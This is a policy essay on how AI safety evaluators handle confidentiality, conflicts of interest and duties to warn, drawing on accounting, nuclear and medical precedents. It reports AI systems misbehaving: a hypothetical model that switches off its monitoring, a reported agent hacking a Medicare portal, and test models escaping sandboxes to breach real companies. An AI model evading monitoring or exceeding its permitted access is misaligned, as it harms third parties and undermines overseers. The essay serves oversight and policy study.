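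There is also a scientific reason to keep tests separate from penalties. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. If passing brought official approval, labs would also have more reason to train their models for the test.

Suppose the UK institute learned six weeks before launch that Lab A's model switches off its monitoring. The institute could urge Lab A to fix the flaw and could warn ministers, but it could not delay the release. If Lab A released the model anyway, the government would know about a danger that it could not prevent and might not be allowed to disclose.

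A lab can also decline to share a model before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to the UK institute, which had never happened before. Anthropic had given access only to American organisations and was working with the US government to widen it, so it may not have been trying to avoid scrutiny. The institute must have got access within weeks, because its October study included Mythos 5.1, but it missed the chance to find problems before release, while Anthropic could still change its plans.

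Voluntary testers do have some influence through what they publish, and the UK institute has become bolder in its publications. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple. In September 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* named both the model and its misbehaviour in the title. The institute had tested the model before its release but published the finding some weeks afterwards. OpenAI apparently did not cut off access in response, since the institute still had GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning for its October study. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one lab tolerated criticism of a model it had already released.

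CAISI has no enforcement power over labs, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which does. According to Jones, the department raised concerns in the summer of 2026 that users could bypass the safeguards on an earlier generation of Mythos models, and the Trump administration temporarily banned exports of those models. Jones does not connect the ban with CAISI's tests, but a lab that thinks its test results might lead to an export ban has a reason to be guarded with CAISI.

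### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is both a regulator and a tester. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a lab's safety documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

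The Commission can then ask the lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The labs' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so by December there had been little time to see how enforcement would work.

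These powers solve the problem of labs declining to be tested, but they are less useful for finding out things that officials do not know to ask about. Lab A's engineers mentioned their training method to an evaluator while they were solving a problem together. They would be unlikely to mention it in a written reply to the Commission, checked by lawyers, unless the question covered it. The powers apply to models on the EU market, so a lab might resist questions about a model it uses only inside its American offices.

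American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish pilots, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Governments could set up AI testing in a similar way. The tester would keep ordinary findings confidential but would have to report the most serious hazards to a body that can act on them, and labs would know in advance which findings it had to report.

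The exception would make labs less candid about the hazards that matter most, since a lab that feared a recall would have good reason to keep quiet. Such a tester would therefore also need a legal right to a minimum level of access, so that a lab could not avoid the exception by withholding the model. The EU has given its regulator such a right, and the UK institute has built the working relationships that make engineers willing to talk. A government that wanted both would do better to give the access right to a tester separate from the regulator than to ask the same officials to win a lab's confidence and decide its fine.

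## Private evaluators who advise or report to regulators

Governments rely on private evaluators too, since few officials have tested an unreleased model themselves. METR, for example, advises the European AI Office and works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator in this position knows things about the labs that officials would like to know, and it may also learn details of upcoming rules that would interest the labs.

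### Advice that nobody can check

An evaluator that has worked inside several labs can give a government much better advice than one that has only read their public reports. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator knows that the draft monitoring rules would miss Lab A's flaw. It could recommend an extra clause, such as requiring monitoring software to run on a separate machine that the model can't reach. The clause might be good, but the evaluator couldn't tell officials why they need it. Lab B couldn't object that it doesn't have the problem, because it wouldn't know what the problem was.

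Outsiders would find it hard to tell bad advice from good. The evaluator might be generalising from one lab with an unusual flaw, or recommending a safeguard that one client already has and its rivals would have to build.

Strict contract terms like OpenAI's would probably forbid such advice anyway. The evaluator can often support a recommendation with published evidence instead, such as METR's public warning that AI systems might cover up their misbehaviour. If the only good evidence is confidential, the evaluator could ask Lab A for permission to explain it. But even telling officials that such evidence exists reveals some information, so an evaluator that advises governments should agree with its lab clients beforehand on what it may tell officials.

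### The PwC scandal in Australia

Information can also leak from a government to its adviser's private clients, and the clearest precedent comes from tax law. In December 2013 Peter Collins, a partner at the accounting firm PwC in Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury that let him join private consultations on new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. According to the Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023), he shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad, and some of them passed it on to clients or potential clients. PwC used the information to sell companies ways around a law that took effect in January 2016. The first round of this work brought in at least A$2.5 million and put A$180 million of tax a year at risk.

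By April 2016 the Australian Taxation Office had noticed that companies were trying to avoid the new law, and it later demanded documents from the big accounting firms. PwC withheld many of them, making thousands of claims of legal professional privilege. By the end of 2017 the tax office had found, in the documents it received, hints of a breach of confidence. But secrecy rules stopped it from giving the Treasury details, so it could express only general concerns. In February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

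The police looked at some of the documents, but after about a year they and the tax office concluded there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office then referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents. The board banned him for two years and ordered PwC to manage its conflicts of interest better. Newspapers reported this in January 2023, and in May a Senate committee published 144 pages of redacted PwC emails, about seven years after the tax office first noticed the schemes.

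The emails harmed PwC far more than the board's penalties did. Its Australian chief executive, Tom Seymour, stepped down within a week. The firm suspended nine partners, and the Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation. PwC listed 63 current or former partners and staff who had received the confidential information by email, but identified only four as involved in a breach of confidence. It promised to separate its government work from the rest of the firm, then sold that business for one Australian dollar. Hundreds of partners and thousands of staff left because of the scandal, according to a press report reposted by the blog amediadragon (2025), though some presumably moved with the business PwC sold. In September 2025 the Tax Practitioners Board (2025) ended Seymour's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for four years.

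PwC's global office also refused to release a report by the law firm Linklaters, so the public had to rely on PwC's account of the findings. According to Brown's *PwC executives accused of 'thumbing nose at parliament'*, the report cleared overseas partners of using the information for commercial gain.

An AI evaluator could do a lab a similar favour. If Lab A learned which tests a government planned to require, it could train its model to pass them. A regulator might also find this harder to detect than the tax office did, because a lab that complies with a rule before it exists looks responsible. Accenture would be more tempted than METR, because it has other business ties to Anthropic.

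Evaluators can keep a government's plans secret more easily than a lab's training methods, because the plans usually become public within months. Staff who have seen draft rules could stay away from lab work until the government publishes them. This would burden a small evaluator much less than a year's cooling-off period.

### Three conflicts from government contracting

American procurement law distinguishes three kinds of organisational conflict of interest: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, set out these categories in *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 case about a military healthcare contract. The Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of 2022 uses the same terms. The detailed rules have long been in subpart 9.5 of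 the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government began to overhaul in 2025. These rules don't cover METR's work for labs or for the European AI Office, but they help explain why no single remedy works for every conflict.

A contractor has unequal access to information if it learns something on one government job that helps it win another, such as a competitor's prices. An AI evaluator would have this advantage if it helped a government plan a testing programme and then bid to run it. The government could give every bidder the same information, or the evaluator could separate the staff who planned the programme from those preparing the bid.

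Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the requirements for work it hopes to get. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends that the field accredit auditors and that governments build audits into their purchasing rules. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all be natural candidates for accreditation. The paper says that its authors do not speak for their employers, and good rules would be hard to write without such people. But a requirement for long experience with unreleased models, for example, would sound reasonable and exclude nearly every new competitor.

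An information barrier would not stop an expert from favouring her employer's methods, because she needs no confidential information to do so. The usual remedy in federal contracting is to exclude the firm from the later work, but this is unattractive in AI because there are so few evaluators. A government could instead publish the advice it receives from evaluators and have officials with no stake in the outcome decide.

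An organisation's objectivity is impaired if it has to judge its own work, or a company whose success matters to it. If the European Commission asked METR whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, METR would be judging a lab whose cooperation it needs. It might also have to contradict a report it had already published. The GAO has repeatedly found that information barriers do little to reduce this conflict, because the whole organisation shares the interest. Another evaluator would have to do the assessment, or at least check it.

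### The nuclear industry's shared evaluator

In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, American nuclear power companies founded a shared evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still fund. Its teams, which include experts borrowed from other plants, visit each commercial plant about every two years and give the operator a confidential report and a grade. INPO also collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes and shares the lessons with its members.

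The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, has a memorandum of agreement with INPO. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluation of a plant, normally on site and without taking a copy. They check whether INPO's view of the plant is consistent with their own and whether INPO has found a significant safety problem that needs follow-up. Someone could file a freedom of information request for a copy in the NRC's files.

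A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for another set of INPO's reports, about safety-related events at plants. INPO had provided them on condition that the NRC would not release them without permission. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

Confidential criticism does not always work. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had already criticised the plant's managers in private, but they had not fixed the problems.

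Nuclear operators have more reason than AI labs to share what they learn. Many sell electricity in different regions, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. More importantly, the NRC has its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down without INPO's help. The US has no comparable AI regulator, so if the government relied on METR the way the NRC uses INPO, it would have little else to fall back on.

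### New laws on private evaluators

Several American states have begun to write private evaluators into law. In general, the new laws deal more thoroughly with payment than with confidentiality.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must labs have an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the lab hires a qualified auditor |
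| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | State Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | No; pilot programme | State Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed | Yes, every six months (as introduced) | US Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, every six months | CAISI |
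| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs | – |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect; labs choose whether to sign | Usually, for signatories' riskiest models | Nobody; the lab chooses |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires independent audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires them under its frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois act, the lab and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lab must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes under the act. The lab may impose confidentiality requirements, limit notes and copies,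 and make the auditor work on the lab's premises.

The state sees less than the auditor does. The lab publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the lab may still redact it. Redactions must be necessary for purposes such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and the lab has to explain them as far as it safely can. But officials can't easily check an explanation without seeing the redacted text. For example, they might learn that Lab A's model switches off its monitoring, but not what triggers it. Reading full reports on site, as the NRC does, would let them see more while creating few new copies.

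The auditor must also describe its conflicts of interest in its report, but the Act's rules for auditors don't address work for rival labs or for governments.

California's SB 813 is voluntary. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The agency must also consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. IVOs can redact trade secrets from their annual reports to the state, but the law gives them no general duty to keep a lab's information confidential.

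SB 813 also creates a risk of biased rules. The agency must consult a range of interested parties as appropriate, which can include auditors and IVOs, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a private group that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let a developer with a certified model start any lawsuit over harm with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. This makes a favourable audit less valuable and so reduces the temptation to shape the rules.

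The companion law, AB 1405, has stricter conflict rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess a system they helped design, and nobody may negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. The law covers only audits of compliance with state law. If METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been such an audit, the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to step aside or end the talks.

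A 2025 draft of AB 1405 also limited what auditors could disclose about their clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the exceptions, which included a client's written permission, a subpoena and an official inquiry from a government regulator. Another exception would have let auditors share a client's information with other auditors for professional consultation, which might have exposed one lab's secrets to a rival's auditor. Legislators dropped the clause, so labs will depend mainly on their contracts for confidentiality, although licensed accountants also have a professional duty to protect it. The dropped clause would also have given evaluators a clear right to answer a regulator's questions.

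California requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years, while Illinois lets labs stop auditors from keeping material. An auditing firm that wanted to use one audit for both states would have to agree with the lab on who keeps the evidence.

Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot programme. It also requires a policy institute to evaluate the programme and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass an IVO's assessment can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient IVO.

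Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo assessments by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. According to the news site Transformer, the bill had been revised by December to also let the government block dangerous models, which would make labs warier of what an evaluator might report. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license the IVOs. Since CAISI tests models itself, it would be licensing organisations that do similar work. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would help them publish bad news but might leave a lab with no remedy if an evaluator carelessly leaked its secrets. Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the secrecy laws for officials would apply.

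In the EU, labs can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to bring in independent outside evaluators for models that could pose a risk to the whole EU, except in cases such as when a lab has searched and found nobody qualified. The lab reports the results to the AI Office and can leave sensitive details out of any public summary, so this regulator gets more information than Illinois does. The code also bars labs from storing and analysing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. That protects an evaluator's know-how, though it would be hard to enforce.

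The AI Office also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert it to dangerous models. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, panel members must be independent of any AI provider, keep what they learn confidential and publish a declaration of interests. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same standard of independence. Labs give METR free access to their models, so it is unclear whether a METR researcher would meet that standard.

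### Tiered reporting and the Lab A case

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving each body only the version of an evaluation it needs. An oversight body, public or private, would license IVOs, review their work and receive every full report, but would not test models itself.

| Recipient | What it would receive | What it might learn about Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| The lab and the oversight body | Full findings, including confidential information | The flaw, its trigger and the training method |
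| Regulators and courts | Full findings where the lab needs to take corrective action | The same |
| Arbitrators and review panels | The parts relevant to a dispute | The evidence that Lab A contests |
| Businesses that use the model, and insurers | Findings relevant to their own use | That the model may switch off monitoring during long tasks |
| Legislators and standards bodies | Anonymous, pooled findings | That a model has switched off its monitoring |
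| The public | Pooled findings and a formal statement of the result and its limits | Whether the evaluation found serious problems |

If Lab A refused to explain its training method, the evaluator could go to an arbitration authority, whose decision would be final and legally binding. Lab A could offer an alternative, such as letting the evaluator compare models trained with and without the method. If important evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so Lab A could not pass by withholding information. If Lab A disputed the finding, one or more other IVOs would review it.

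This would solve much of the problem with policy advice. A regulator that received the full findings could see the gap in its own draft rules without a hint from the evaluator. If legislators were writing the rules, however, they would get only pooled findings. These might be enough to fix the draft, but there are so few frontier labs that Lab B might guess whose model had the flaw.

Lab B would receive no report on Lab A, but the pooled findings would also go to the body that sets testing standards, which could require a general check for disabled monitoring on every lab's models. The evaluator would then no longer have to decide for itself whether it may take its test from Lab A to Lab B. This may be the proposal's best feature, but setting that requirement would probably take longer than the month before the evaluator is due at Lab B. The pooled findings are also meant to cover recurring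 failures, so they might leave out Lab A's flaw if it is the first of its kind.

Time is a problem at Lab A as well. Kalkar and colleagues would give the company a "defined opportunity" to respond, fix the flaw and have the evaluator retest the model, but they don't say how long the company should have. Lab A plans to release the model in six weeks, and a dispute could easily last longer.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which would remove one of the incentives behind the PwC scandal. Another of their principles is that those who set the rules should not apply them. If a government applied that principle literally, METR would have to choose between helping the AI Office develop its methods and assessing the labs. A milder version would let evaluators give technical advice in public but leave the decisions to others.

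Most of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet, and they would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. The IVOs that reviewed a dispute over Lab A's model might well work for Lab B too. The oversight body would hold full reports on every lab, so it would have the same confidentiality problem as METR, on a larger scale. It could follow the NRC's practice and read the most sensitive parts at the labs instead of collecting copies, which would leave less for hackers to steal.

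## When a discovered hazard overrides confidentiality

Two weeks before Lab A's planned launch, the evaluator still thinks the model could break into other companies' systems once customers give it long tasks, while the lab's engineers think the test exaggerates the problem. The evaluator wants to warn someone who could delay the launch or prepare for it. But under a contract like those OpenAI has published excerpts from, it can disclose very little without the lab's consent beyond what the law requires.

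| Whom the evaluator tells | What the contract permits | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible manager | Full disclosure | Nothing needed |
| The lab's board | Usually full disclosure, ideally by a named route | Nothing needed |
| A government | What the law requires or the lab agrees to | Protection for some individuals, mostly if they report lawbreaking |
| Outsiders at risk | What the lab agrees to | No general duty to warn; an English court might excuse a warning |
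| Rival labs | What the lab agrees to | Competition law limits what else the evaluator may pass on |
| The public | What the lab approves or does not redact | Very little protection |

### Inside the lab

The first two steps are legally easy, because the evaluator is telling the lab about its own model. They can also work quickly. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. However, METR's report describes no formal procedure for what happens if Anthropic refuses to fix a problem.

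A manager responsible for safety may play down a finding that would delay a launch, or may lack the authority to stop the launch. The board has that authority but usually hears about safety from management. For example, OpenAI said after the Hugging Face incident that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. An evaluator with direct access to that committee, as Transluce has, can give it a second opinion. Charnock and colleagues suggest the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a comparable body at Anthropic. The trust is separate from the company, so a contract should state that the evaluator may speak to it.

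The evaluator also needs to find out what the board decided. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator that has left the lab may learn this only at its next review. At Lab A, that review would come after the launch, so the contract should require the board to reply by a fixed date.

### Who has to tell the government

In California and the EU, the duty to report an AI incident falls on the developer. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives its signatories specific deadlines for a first report:

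| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
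| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

These rules mostly concern harm that has already happened. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This comes closest to Lab A's flaw, but the law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lab A could argue that it has nothing to report because the evaluator designed its test to provoke this behaviour. That argument would be much weaker if the model had deceived Lab A's own engineers in the same way during ordinary work.

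SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Lab A launched the model with a misleading account of that risk, it would break the law even if nobody had been hurt. But the evaluator could not be sure of a violation until it read the account, probably on launch day.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires an outside evaluator to report an incident. The evaluator could still use California's reporting system, which must accept reports from the public. But that report would be voluntary, so the exception in OpenAI's terms for legally required disclosures would not apply.

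### Whistleblowers who work for someone else

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only a developer's own employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's researchers at Anthropic have employee-like access but are not Anthropic employees. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers.

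Federal law fills a small part of this gap. Besides the limited protection in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors from retaliation when they report suspected fraud. These protections might help a researcher who believes that Google or Meta is deceiving investors about a dangerous model, but they would be much less useful to one who believes only that the model is dangerous.

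The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People who report through the proper channels are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they have reasonable grounds to think the report is necessary to reveal a breach. Britain's whistleblowing law also covers dangers to health or safety that involve no lawbreaking. But it mainly governs what employers may do to their own workers, so it might not stop a lab from suing the evaluator that employs the whistleblower.

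Even where a law protects the researcher, her organisation could lose access to the lab. An evaluator that depends on labs' invitations has to consider this risk before supporting her.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a breach shows the risk of leaving notification to the developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to reach non-public data at a government health institute. It then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

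OpenAI did not discover this until August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

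During those 29 days, the agency did not know that its portal had a vulnerability that anyone on the internet might find. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. A two-line warning in August would have let them start fixing it a month earlier, even if OpenAI could not yet explain what its agent had done. The EU code allows for such incomplete early warnings by asking for a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

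The Australian government was slow too. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. A shorter deadline would have achieved less without a contact point staffed around the clock.

California's law probably did not cover the breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent was not deceiving OpenAI. If it had, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before it sent its email, and would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but Services Australia did not know about the breach and so could not report it.

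An outside evaluator working at OpenAI might have seen the security team's record on August 12. Under terms like Transluce's, it could have pressed OpenAI's executives and then the board's safety committee to warn Australia, but it would have had no clear right to email Services Australia directly.

### How other professions decide

Auditors of American listed companies have a procedure for this situation. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells them what to do when they come across a possible illegal act:

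1. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, and the company fails to take timely and appropriate action, the auditor reports to the full board. This step applies only if the failure is serious enough to justify changing the auditor's usual opinion or resigning.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
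4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. Resigning does not remove this duty.

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the conclusions in that report. The procedure also lets the company report the problem itself first, so the auditor bypasses its client only after the client has failed twice. For an AI evaluator, the third step would be the most useful one to adopt, because the evaluator would know from a missing copy of the notice that the lab had not warned anyone.

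Auditors seldom escalate problems to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 reports in roughly the first seven years. Companies may have dealt with problems early because they knew they would otherwise be reported, or auditors may have avoided conclusions that would oblige them to report a client.

The international ethics code for accountants gives them more discretion. Since 2017 it has let them report a client's lawbreaking to an appropriate authority without breaching the code's duty of confidentiality, even where no law requires the report. An accountant who believes a client is about to break the law in a way that would cause substantial harm to the public may report it immediately, without going through management first, unless local law forbids it. Under the code, leaving the client is not a substitute for other action that may be needed.

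Both sets of rules depend on lawbreaking, so they would help little if Lab A's model were dangerous but legal. Medicine offers a closer comparison. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a man held in a secure hospital after killing five people wanted to move towards release, and his lawyers hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support his case. Egdell concluded that the man was still dangerous and had a long-standing interest in home-made bombs. The lawyers dropped the application and kept the report to themselves. Egdell sent it to the hospital and pressed for the government to see it too. The English Court of Appeal held that public safety justified this, despite his duty of confidence to the patient.

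Egdell's position resembled the evaluator's. A client hired him for an expert opinion, disliked the answer and shelved it. His case was stronger because the danger was real and the report went only to people responsible for the patient's detention. An evaluator that told a government security agency about Lab A's flaw might have a similar defence in England, but one that published the trigger online almost certainly would not. In either case, the evaluator would have to disclose the flaw before knowing whether a court would accept its defence.

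### Fund of Funds v. Arthur Andersen

An evaluator with several clients can also discover that one of them is harming another. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen faced this problem in the late 1960s, when it audited both Fund of Funds, an offshore investment fund, and King Resources, which sold the fund oil and gas interests. The fund expected to pay prices at least as good as those King offered its other customers. Andersen knew from auditing King that the fund was paying far more but did not tell the fund.

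In *Fund of Funds v. Arthur Andersen* (1982), a federal judge in New York upheld a jury's finding that Andersen was liable to a fund it audited. The jury had awarded the fund about $80 million. Andersen argued that it owed confidentiality to another client, King. It could have told the fund or resigned, but it could not keep auditing the fund while staying silent.

Telling the other client is also risky. At about the same time, another accounting firm, Alexander Grant, warned some of its clients that Consolidata, a payroll company that was also a client, was in financial trouble. Consolidata sued for breach of confidence and won.

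If Lab A's model broke into Lab B's servers during a test, the evaluator would be in Andersen's position, knowing that one client had harmed another. It could not honestly assess Lab B's security while hiding the breach. Resigning from its work for Lab B would avoid that dishonesty, but the way into Lab B's servers would remain open.

The evaluator could avoid this choice by putting a clause in every lab's contract before any work begins. The clause would let the evaluator tell a client that somebody had breached its systems and how to fix the vulnerability, without revealing anything about how the responsible model was trained. Labs have a selfish reason to accept, since each could be the next victim.

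The ruling gives less support for warning parties who are not clients, because Andersen owed its duty to the fund as a client. A hospital or a software company that Lab A's model attacks has no contract with the evaluator, so it would need a different legal basis for expecting a warning.

### One testing contractor and four labs

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All the tests involved Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks for models to attack. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed that the same issue was behind all four disclosures. The labs had told their models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

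| Date (2026) | How the warning travelled |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses the separate Hugging Face breach |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| End of July | Google also learns of its incidents |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public |
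| August 4 | OpenAI tells the public |
| By August 7 | Meta confirms its incident |
| September 18 | Google's confirmation appears in the press |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious of the three incidents, a model took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

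The timing suggests that Anthropic's notice led Irregular to warn the other labs, though neither company's account confirms this. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also told it about related incidents at other labs. A warning therefore passed between competitors within days, through a shared contractor. Irregular was unusually well placed to give one because the misconfiguration was in its own test environment, so it could describe the fault without revealing how any lab had trained its model. The evaluator in the Lab A case could not do this so easily, because the flaw results from Lab A's training method.

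The public had to wait for each lab to decide whether to disclose its incidents. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that its incidents did not require public disclosure. It had some grounds for this, since Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies' systems (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). But Google was judging how serious its own model's behaviour had been, and outsiders could not question that judgment for about seven weeks because they did not know about it.

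Because its investigation was still under way, Irregular declined on August 7 to say whether any other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Its website already listed Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, so a reader could have guessed which lab to ask next. Irregular may have been protecting client confidentiality, but it was also protecting itself, since its own test environment was at fault.

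Later in August, Irregular published its findings without saying how many incidents there had been. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular also did not say whether anyone had contacted the affected third parties, although OpenAI had said that those in its case had been contacted. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular plans to share information faster among those involved, and it would help if that included the affected third parties.

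OpenAI's July 21 announcement led Anthropic to discover the breaches in Irregular's tests, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review after the same incident. Neither lab had noticed these intrusions when they happened. If OpenAI had dealt with Hugging Face privately, both labs might have taken much longer to look for them.

### Would labs refuse access?

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report exceptional cases to a government with few redactions. The contract would define what counts as exceptional, such as a possible violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. They accept that this reporting could make labs less willing to take part and may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

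The fear is reasonable because an American lab can still do without most outside evaluations, whereas a listed company cannot escape Section 10A by going without an auditor, since it needs one to stay listed. If evaluators had to report every dangerous finding, a cautious lab could invite fewer of them or keep them away from its incident logs. The labs that let evaluators investigate most thoroughly would then have the most findings reported to the authorities.

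A narrow duty to warn victims would discourage labs from granting access much less than a broad duty would. When a model has already broken into someone's systems, the victim is identifiable, the warning can be short, and the lab has little legitimate interest in keeping the victim ignorant. A rule could give the lab two business days to notify the victim and send the evaluator a copy. If no copy arrived, the evaluator would have to notify the victim and a public authority. The evaluator would disclose which system the model entered and how, but nothing about training. OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by mid-August under such a rule.

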